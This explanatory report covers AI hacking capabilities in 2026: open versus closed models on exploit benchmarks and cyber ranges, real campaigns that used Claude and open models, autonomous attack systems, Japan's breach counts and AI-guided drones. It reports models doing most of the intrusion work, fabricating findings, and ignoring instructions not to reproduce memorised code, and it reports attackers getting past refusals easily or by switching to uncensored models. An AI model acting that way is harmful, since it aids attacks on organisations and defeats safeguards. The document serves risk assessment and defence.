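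Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but scores from other testers support the comparison. Those testers scored GLM-5.3 between 52% and 61% on ExploitBench, and CAISI measured 57% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview came out in April and GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so the lag in exploit writing was between four and five months. Open models had therefore matched most of April's jump in this one skill without the lag growing. By then, the closed frontier had advanced again with Mythos 5.

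The security company Irregular tested how well open models carry out longer attacks. Its CyScenarioBench contains 13 scenarios in which a model must choose a route through a simulated network, coordinate steps that depend on one another and recover from mistakes. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model had solved any of them. Kimi K3 was the first open model to solve one, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.3 then solved three at least once, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

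### Why the gap depends on the test

GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws and 24 percentage points behind it at exploiting them. GLM-5.2 had shown a similar pattern. It matched American models at investigation and bug-finding in evaluations by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But CAISI found that it scored only about half as much as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench.

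An attacker needs to both find flaws and exploit them. A defender who finds a flaw can often repair it without writing an exploit, although defenders do write exploits to check how serious a flaw is. An open model that is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them may therefore be somewhat more useful to defenders than its overall hacking score suggests. GLM-5.3's gains, however, were largest in the later stages of exploitation.

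#### Small differences add up over a long attack

The length of a task matters as much as the kind of skill, because the chances of success at each step multiply, as they do in long laboratory tasks. If a model completes each of n equally hard steps with probability q, its chance of completing the whole attack is

P = qⁿ

The Last Ones has 32 steps (n = 32). Kimi K3 completed one run in ten, which corresponds to a success rate per step (q) of about 93%. A model that completes seven runs in ten has a q of about 99%. The two models would score only six points apart on a test of single steps, but the second completes the full attack seven times as often.

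The formula is only a rough guide because real steps are not equally hard. It predicts that the weaker model would complete about 12 steps on average and the stronger one about 27. The testers measured 17 for Kimi K3 and 28.5 for the best American models, so the prediction is too low for Kimi K3 but correctly shows it completing fewer steps than the American models.

Irregular's results for Kimi K3 fit this explanation. The model did well on short tasks, solved a long scenario for the first time, and had no confirmed successes on FrontierCyber, a set of open-ended searches for flaws in real targets. Irregular concludes that the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with keeping a long operation on track and recovering from setbacks.

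This also means the gap on long attacks could close abruptly. If a model's success rate on each step rose from 93% to 97%, its chance of completing all 32 steps would rise from about 10% to 38%. Someone who watched only the short tests would see a four-point gain and might not expect a large change on long attacks.

#### What a model remembers

Some of the models' apparent skill at finding flaws may come from memory. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 by inserting flaws into open-source programs and asking the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which helped it see what had changed. This sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported a conclusion it had already reached. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memory does not necessarily make open models look closer to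 the frontier than they are. But it makes the test a poor guide to how well any model would find flaws in software it has never seen.

In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code after Irregular told it not to. A follower using the model as an agent might therefore have trouble keeping it within limits, such as a list of permitted targets.

The flaws in ExploitBench are also public, and a model's training data may include descriptions of them. But known flaws are still useful to attackers. Much of the harm from hacking comes from flaws that the software's makers have already fixed, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. Many organisations are slow to install the fix, and the fix helps attackers find the flaw. A model that turns published fixes into working exploits leaves organisations less time to update their systems.

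### How much the set-up changes the result

Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly published the conclusion that GLM-5.3 was worse than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits. In its first ExploitBench run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute's researchers then read the records and found that GLM-5.3 had not submitted anything for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks.

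The problem was in the harness. After the researchers changed three settings that control how it handles the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, GLM-5.3's score rose almost fourteenfold, to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. They changed all three settings at once, so they do not know how much each one mattered.

Testers have now measured the two GLM models on ExploitBench several times:

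| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, revised settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |
| CAISI, early July | 21.4% | – |
| UK AISI and CAISI, late July | 24% | – |
| Z.ai, August | – | 54.4% |
| CAISI, September (best of three attempts) | – | about 61% |

Apart from the faulty run, the results agree fairly well, and allowing three attempts explains some of the difference between CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 and the others. A faulty harness could hide nearly all of the model's ability, but with a working harness, the choice of tester mattered much less. Anyone who sees a very low score for a new open model should therefore check the records before taking it as reassurance.

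With the revised settings, GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of exploit on 8 of the 41 flaws, including arbitrary code execution on 7. GLM-5.2 reached that level on none, and Claude Opus 4.8 on one. The institute appears to have reused an earlier score of 33% for Opus 4.8 instead of testing it again with comparable care. CAISI measured Opus 4.8 at 38%, still well below GLM-5.3. By this measure, an open model was better at writing exploits than a leading closed model that Anthropic had put on general sale a few months earlier. Running all 41 tasks cost the institute an estimated $679, or about $17 each.

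On 2 October, the institute had reported that advanced exploit writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It based this on GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3's weights were already public. Careful testing had taken long enough that the finding was out of date when it appeared. The institute published the new results four weeks later.

None of these testers tried to get the most out of the open models. AISI says it did no special tuning, so it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it, without fine-tuning it for hacking. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests such fine-tuning might add little, but gpt-oss was a much weaker model, and Z.ai's own post-training made a large difference to GLM-5.3. A well-funded follower could also build a harness for one kind of attack and improve it over many attempts. None of these testers did that for an open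 model.

### What the tests leave out

The ranges have no active defenders or software that blocks suspicious behaviour, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. The Last Ones range also starts the attacker inside the network, and its designers deliberately built in a route to the end. AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it and gives it initial access.

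ExploitBench is similarly artificial because it runs V8 alone, whereas a real browser confines V8 in a protective layer called a sandbox. Someone who takes control of V8 would usually still have to break out of the sandbox to take over the computer.

These omissions probably make every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company's defended network. They should have less effect on the estimated lag, because open and closed models face the same easy conditions. But weak tuning can make the lag look longer than it is, because it can lower an open model's score without changing the closed model's.

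The lag could be longer against real defenders if stealth requires the reliability that open models lack. A model that makes many mistakes before finding an approach that works can still succeed on an unmonitored test range, but on a real network each mistake gives defenders another chance to detect the attack.

The lag is also a poor guide to which model an attacker can use. CAISI and AISI tested the American models with most safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, and ordinary customers cannot buy them in that state. The open models' safeguards did little to prevent misuse in these tests. The best hacking model available to a follower without special access may therefore be an open one, even when closed models are several months ahead.

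### The frontier in December

While open models were catching up with Mythos Preview, AISI was building harder ranges with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the end. On 1 December AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

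GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network, a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the model's hacking safeguards. The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

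This was hard to predict from the short tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 94% of short tasks in simulated network attacks, and GPT-6 Astra on 100%. Yet with that six-point gain, the models went from never solving Zero Energy to always solving it, roughly as one would expect from the arithmetic for long attacks.

Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench and was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on its own scale. GLM-5.3 had scored between 52% and 61%. Because Astra reached the maximum score, ExploitBench can no longer measure how far the frontier has moved beyond open models, though it can still measure how open models improve.

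Models had hardly improved at avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into any fully hardened target, although Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Organisations that monitor their networks and keep them well protected may therefore still have an advantage that the ranges do not measure.

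The tests described here do not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model since November, so the current gap is uncertain. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by October. If the lag of four to seven months still holds, an open model will be able to solve Zero Energy in the first half of 2027. It could take longer if the remaining difficulty is reliability over long attacks, where open models have been furthest behind, or if American limits on computing delay the next Chinese releases. It could happen sooner if another developer trains for hacking as intensively as Z.ai did.

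## Attackers who use commercial and open models

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its Claude model to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but gives no evidence for this. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins.

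Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, breaking into systems and sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

If a model does a fraction f of the work on each operation, the same staff can run up to

S = 1 / (1 − f)

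times as many operations. That is five times as many at 80% and ten times as many at 90%. The real gain may have been smaller, because Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its claims. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

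The group was already skilled and well funded. It used mostly free, standard security tools and put its own engineering into connecting them to Claude, which makes this a case of integration. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially run attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because these attackers had people who could build the system and recognise a false result. It is stronger evidence that a capable state group could use Claude to do much more of what it already did. The group also depended on a closed model, so Anthropic could ban its accounts.

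### How much skill attackers still need

Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed logs of what attackers typed into commercial tools such as Claude Code and Google's Gemini. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, had collected the logs from the attackers' own computers. Some attackers were writing malicious software and others were expanding criminal campaigns. Many were looking for software flaws, in some cases for the rewards that companies pay for reporting them.

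Attackers' gains from AI depended largely on the skill they already had. Beginners made malware that technically worked but did little, and they could hardly improve it. Experts used the same kinds of tools to build sophisticated and complex software. This fits the trial by Yu and colleagues, in which experienced security testers gained a great deal from a model.

Safeguards made little difference. Most attackers persuaded the models to comply without sophisticated methods. When one model refused, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. An attacker who can use both commercial and uncensored models therefore gets the convenience of a commercial service most of the time and loses little when it refuses.

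Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. According to CyberScoop, the report concludes that state-backed hackers no longer have an edge in skill over criminals working alone, because of AI. Its cases include a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran an "exploit foundry" and a Russian state-linked group that targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026) reports that in several cases, people mainly chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

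How each company chose its cases may explain much of the disagreement. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel activity, so its report would tend to include the rare beginner who did unusually well. Talos also described attackers who achieved very little. AI may well let a few unskilled people match a state group while most still get poor results.

The attackers in Anthropic's hacking cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the cases involved the company's strongest models, the Mythos and Fable class. By summer 2026, open models had matched some of the Opus models on hacking tests, so a follower with an open model could probably have done much of the same work.

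An earlier Anthropic analysis covered a larger and less selective group, the 832 accounts the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Aesop Academy (2026) reports that about two-thirds of them used AI to write malicious software or otherwise prepare an attack. The share of attackers Anthropic rated medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% over the year. Part of that rise could come from Anthropic getting better at spotting serious attackers.

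Anthropic recorded 13,873 malicious actions in that analysis, about 17 per account, and every one fitted an existing category in the standard catalogue of attackers' behaviour. AI could still have added something new, because the catalogue classifies single actions. Anthropic points out that it has no entry for an AI system that runs a whole attack by itself. An attacker could also go from one victim a month to one an hour using only actions already in the catalogue.

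### Attacks that run without a person

In May 2026, Google reported the first "zero-day" exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Google may have stopped the attacker before the exploit was widely used. In September, it described a criminal who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large theft of login details in under six hours, according to CyberInsider. But Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

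Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a system that the group's analysts found on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims. The system turned newly published software fixes into attacks and launched them without anyone's approval. The stolen data appeared to come from French websites in media, entertainment and education.

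The system's files contained comments in Russian, so Google believes the operator speaks Russian, but it did not name a group or a state (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). That caution is sensible, since comments reveal at most the language of whoever wrote them, and an attacker can copy or plant them.

The system used several frontier models together with models running on the operator's own machines, so the case does not show what either kind could have done alone. The operator was skilled enough to assemble the system. AI removed the need for a person at each step, which had limited the gain in the 2025 example to five to ten times as many operations. False results also matter less to an operator like this one, who loses almost nothing when an attack on one of thousands of websites fails.

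Google also counted 22 zero-day flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. Google did not show that AI caused the increase. Counts of supposed exploits can also mislead. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

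### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Its main finding, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), was that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC said none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than human ones, but also noisy, which makes them easier to detect for now.

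The attackers mostly used free software designed for legitimate security testers. They ran it on cheap open models or on commercial models accessed through illegal resellers, which meant they didn't need accounts in their own names. If a reseller's account is banned, the attacker can buy access from someone else. Resale gives attackers some of the benefits of an open model without the expense of running one.

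Criminals and state-sponsored groups both use these tools. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports an FBI warning from 13 November that attackers had used one of them since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and energy. Attackers also reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October. Google found suspected Chinese espionage groups among the users, and evidence that one was building its own automated system.

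Three weeks before it reported the rise, the NCSC said that experts were not yet seeing exploitation increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true, because attacks can rise sharply even if the number of known flaws rises much faster. Investigators also need time to work out what happened in each incident.

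A fall in cost can do a lot of damage even if the attacks are familiar. For a criminal, an attack is worth attempting if

p × v > c

where p is the chance of success, v is what a successful attack earns and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds. If each takes 20 hours of a skilled person's time at $50 an hour, the attempt costs $1,000, and only victims worth more than $10,000 are worth attacking. If an AI agent with the same success rate costs $50 per attempt, the threshold falls to $500. The example is hypothetical, but the 20 hours and the $50 are close to AISI's figures for an expert and for GLM-5.2 on its simulated company network. Many small organisations that used to be safe because nobody would bother with them would become worth attacking.

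Recent campaigns have each hit many organisations. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes an attacker who stole more than 50,000 passwords, keys and other credentials from over 400 organisations, including Harvard University and the Japanese investment firm SoftBank. The records investigators recovered covered only ten days, so the attacker breached at least 40 organisations a day on average. The attacker used six AI tools and services, each for a particular job, and exploited a flaw that had been public since December 2025. Riley reports that another campaign began four days after two flaws were disclosed and hit hundreds of organisations. The security company GreyNoise believes that the campaign's operators used language models to write their exploits.

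A skilled team could have breached any one of these organisations without AI, but few teams could have breached 40 a day. By making breaches more frequent, AI expanded what the attackers could achieve.

### Japan's breach counts

Businesses in Japan must report breaches of personal data, which gives the country official monthly figures. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) counts reports of breaches by unauthorised access:

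| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Known to affect over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

Reports of personal data breaches in Japan came in about five times as fast over 16 days in early October as in September. Those 16 days brought more very large breaches than the previous six months combined. Businesses had reported 1,256 incidents in all of the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The breaches since April affected a cumulative 260 million people, twice Japan's population, because many people's data leaked more than once.

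The number of attacks may have risen less than the number of reports. When hackers break into a contractor, both the contractor and its clients may report the breach, so one attack on a popular service could generate many reports. The commission also dates each report by when it arrived, not when the attack happened. But the figures omit public bodies and most financial and telecommunications companies.

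The commission counts breaches whether or not the attackers used AI, so its figures don't measure how much AI contributed to the jump. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office said only that attackers may have used AI to research targets and break in, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). The press has gone further. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, and News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* mentions concerns that the hackers used Chinese-developed AI. AI is a plausible cause of such a sudden jump, given what the NCSC and Google saw in the same months.

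### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes three warnings, made when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about what would happen if attackers got hold of a model like it. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states, Anthropic said the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe", and Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos". Lambert considers Mowshowitz's version more reasonable than the other two.

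Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that these fears were wrong. GLM-5.3, which he considered the first open model to reach Mythos Preview's level, had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more attacks, but by accelerating existing trends rather than causing a sudden jump in risk.

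Then disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software came so quickly that people began talking about "Black October", and reports of hacks increased. On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the software industry would have to make expensive changes to how it works. He also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted an unstable period without exaggerating it.

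He still thought the talk of disaster was overblown, partly because finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on the Firefox browser, but a criminal would still have to bring victims to it. He noted that the trouble so far had mostly affected organisations that run large digital products.

Lambert's original evidence was weak because he was writing soon after GLM-5.3's release. It takes time for attackers to adopt a new model and for investigators to notice, and the Google and NCSC findings both came out in November. GLM-5.3 is also a poor test of what would have happened in April, because its weights appeared almost five months after Mythos Preview and defenders had spent those months finding and fixing flaws. A quiet September could mean that the danger was never great or that defenders' head start had worked.

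What happened in the autumn does not prove his critics right either. Reported breaches in Japan were already rising in the summer, and the FBI dates attacks with one of the new tools to August, but GLM-5.3's weights came out only at the end of that month. Free attack software and resold access spread at about the same time, and many new flaws were disclosed. Attackers who exploit familiar weaknesses may not need a model as good as Mythos Preview.

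So far, Lambert's prediction of an acceleration has been more accurate than the prediction of disaster. The NCSC describes faster and cheaper versions of known attacks, and none of the campaigns described here shut down a country's essential services. But calling the outcome "fine" understates what happened, particularly if AI caused a large part of the fivefold increase in Japan.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe made a different argument in mid-2026 that has held up better than either. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argued that attackers most need a model that can work on long tasks unobserved. Companies that run closed models keep records of what their users do, so an attacker who uses a closed model risks exposing both methods and targets. He considered GLM-5.2 the first open model good enough to free attackers from that risk, although it was less capable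 than Mythos Preview. He expected attackers to switch to open models and an underground market to develop for access to them.

The NCSC's account of open models and illegal resellers is close to what Saxe predicted, but the switch is far from complete. Talos found many attackers still using commercial tools, even though these keep records, and the Russian-speaking operator combined frontier models with local ones. One possible reason, suggested by a reader of Saxe's essay, is that the largest open models are hard to run privately and companies that host them may monitor their customers.

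### Whose attacks come to light

Much of the detailed evidence comes from companies that can see only their own services. Anthropic's reports cover misuse of Claude, and Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, warns that the reports probably understate what the most capable attackers do, because those attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. A shift to open models could also make the trend in reported cases misleading. Suppose attackers run 100 operations one year, 80 of them on closed models, and 200 the next, 60 of them on closed models. If developers catch and report half of the operations on closed models each year, reported cases fall from 40 to 30 while attacks double.

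Careless attackers are also easier to study. Talos relied on people who had left their logs behind, and Google's analysts found the automated system because its operator had left a server exposed. Google says that current attack tools give up stealth for speed. The NCSC's conclusion that AI-assisted attacks are noisy and preventable may therefore partly reflect which attacks people notice. A state group that used an open model quietly and well might never appear in these reports.

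Other pressures push companies towards overestimating AI's role in attacks. Google and Anthropic sell AI models, Cisco sells security products, and all three get attention when they announce something new. In their reports, "first" means the first case that the company has seen. Anthropic defines uplift as the harm an attacker caused with AI beyond what the attacker would have caused without it. Nobody can observe the same attack without AI, so Anthropic's analysts have to estimate the difference, and controlled trials are a better way to do that.

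The evidence that attackers used AI is stronger in some cases than in others. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic had its own records of Claude making several requests a second, faster than any person could work. In the theft from 400 organisations, two separate teams of investigators found signs of AI tools in the attacker's operation. Most breaches have no comparable evidence. In the same bulletin, Cimpanu lists the theft of data on 1.2 million people from a waste-management company in Belgium and attacks on at least six banks in Ghana. Cimpanu doesn't mention AI in either case, so it is unclear how much the attackers used it, if at all.

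Breach counts like Japan's avoid some of these problems, because victims must report an attack whichever model the attacker used. They would be much more informative if investigators also recorded any evidence of AI use and of the kind of model involved.

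## Drones guided by commercial chips and software

Russia and Ukraine have both built AI into cheap drones, usually a small image-recognition model running on a computer that costs between tens and a few hundred dollars. Neither country makes frontier models, and the drones did not need them. Their war is the largest test so far of this kind of integration, and the results are mixed. Both sides adapted commercial vision software within a few years, but the best-known claims about how much it helped have little evidence to support them, and both armies also turned to a simpler solution that uses no AI.

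### Why jamming made automation valuable

Most of Ukraine's attack drones are small *first-person-view* (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The video and commands travel by radio, which both armies jam by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. A drone that loses its signal close to the target will probably miss.

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Bondar reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, so pilots often lose control of their drones in the last few seconds, when steering matters most. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even when the link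 works, the video can arrive two or three seconds late, in which time a truck travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

The remedy is *last-mile navigation*. The pilot flies the drone to the area and selects a target on the screen. Software on the drone then follows the target through the camera and steers until impact, even if the link fails. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* quotes a Ukrainian pilot who recalled a strike from 20 kilometres on what looked like a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

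The tracking software only has to follow one object from one image to the next. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this to the focus tracking that decent digital cameras have had for years. The American company Skydio developed its tracking software for consumer drones that followed athletes, and later adapted it for military reconnaissance.

A large general model would be impractical for guiding these drones. It would not run on a computer cheap enough to lose with each drone, and a link to a data centre would be as easy to jam as a link to a pilot. Ukraine's defence ministry also found that small models, each trained on one kind of footage, analysed drone video much more accurately than a single comprehensive model. A country's lag on language or coding tests is therefore almost no guide to how well it can build self-guiding drones.

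### Ukraine's path: small firms, free software and battlefield video

Ukraine retrained publicly available AI models on its own data from the front, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Many small companies then sold guidance as an add-on for other companies' drones. One of them, The Fourth Law, told Bondar that its add-on cost $50 to $100. Soldiers can learn to use such systems in half an hour to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice.

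Integration still required engineering. Another supplier told Bondar that it needed several weeks to a month to fit its system to a new type of drone, even though it had designed the system to work on almost any drone.

Ukraine's most unusual asset is its video. A volunteer team that later joined the defence ministry first trained models on roadside camera footage to recognise Russian vehicles. Those models became much less useful when Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, so the team had to start again with drone footage. It set common rules for labelling images, kept a separate set of images for testing, and let approved companies train their models inside a protected system without removing sensitive data.

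In March 2026 Ukraine gave its allies access to battlefield data for their AI models. The Star's *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that the collection includes millions of labelled images. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (2026) that Ukraine is using the data to gain strategic leverage. Ukraine is a rare case of a state behind the AI frontier that owns something the leading AI companies cannot easily buy or generate.

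However, Bondar told Kyiv Independent that most of the data came from cheap analogue cameras. Models trained on it can distinguish a tank from a person, but they cannot reliably distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

AI guidance was also slow to reach most units. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

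### Russia's path: the Lancet and imported computers

Russia's best-known AI drone is the Lancet, a *loitering munition*, which circles over an area and then dives into its target. In the second half of 2023, Russia introduced a version that could recognise and follow targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Researchers who examined a Lancet's parts that year could trace only the power source to a Russian company, although the manufacturer claims to make the airframe and camera itself. A small computer from the American company Nvidia processed the drone's images, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*.

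The early software was unreliable. In one video from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Breaking Defense pointed out around that time that if the technology had really worked, self-guided drones would have made much of both sides' electronic warfare useless.

In 2024, before AI guidance had matured, Russia began using large numbers of drones connected to their pilots by fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The pilot keeps control all the way to the target, so the drone needs no AI. Ukraine then hurried to catch up but had trouble with quality. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a Ukrainian drone commander said that few models were truly reliable and that there was always a queue for those.

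Ukrainian investigators have kept finding Nvidia computers in new Russian weapons. In August 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence service announced that a new cruise missile contained one, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026). Nvidia had closed its Russian offices and stopped direct sales in 2022, and it released this computer model a year later, so Russia must have obtained it indirectly. In OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*, Nvidia explains that second-hand units are available from many resellers. Russia also uses even cheaper computers made for hobbyists. UNITED24 Media's *British Raspberry Pi Found Powering Russia’s Geran Strike Drone Despite Sanctions* dates their use in one family of long-range drones to 2023.

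Sanctions are much harder to enforce on the computers that guide drones than on the chips used to train frontier models. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of expensive data-centre chips, and such orders are difficult to hide. But a drone maker needs only one small computer per aircraft, and students and start-ups all over the world buy the same product.

Most of these finds come from Ukrainian military intelligence, which publishes them partly to argue for tighter sanctions. There is little doubt about the hardware, because Nvidia has confirmed the identity of some of it from journalists' photographs. It is harder to establish what the computers were doing. For example, Ukraine classifies the Russian V2U drone as AI-enabled, but TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* notes that no other source has confirmed this.

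### How often the drones hit

In the most widely quoted figures, Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so units could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, since a hit takes 5 to 10 attempts on average at the lower rates and about 1.3 at the higher ones.

The figure comes from interviews, not a controlled comparison, and people who make or use a system may remember its successes best. The gain also depends on the pilot. Operators told Bondar that the success rate was only 10–15% for most FPV missions, but 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. A rate of 75% would be 1.5 to 2.5 times what those pilots already achieve, not four or five times. A strike counts as a success if it lands within a reasonable distance of the aiming point, so it may damage a tank without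 destroying it.

The founder of The Fourth Law gave the Kyiv Independent a similar figure, a rise from 20% to 80%. He described it as a preliminary result from one brigade using his company's products. Bondar told the same newspaper that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and worked "mediocrely" at the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War. He said FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away, whereas Bondar had reported months earlier that the average recognition range in combat was 1 kilometre. He also said Ukrainian forces struggled to get small drones close enough to a target to use the guidance.

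That last problem may explain much of the disagreement. A drone's overall chance of success is roughly

P = r × h

where r is the chance that it gets close enough to lock on to a target, and h is the chance that it then hits. Last-mile guidance mainly improves h. Suppose that 40% of drones get close enough, and that guidance raises the hit rate among those from 35% to 80%. The overall rate then rises from 14% to 32%. The software would have more than doubled the number of hits, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise an 80% hit rate, but most drones would still fail.

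Even a small improvement would justify the price. If a drone costs d and its guidance costs m, the average cost of a hit is

C = (d + m) / P

If a drone cost $500 and AI guidance added $70, the guidance would pay for itself once it raised the success rate from 15% to just over 17%. At a 75% success rate, the cost per hit would fall from about $3,300 to $760. Armies would therefore buy AI guidance even if it worked far less well than its makers say, so heavy spending on it is poor evidence for their claims.

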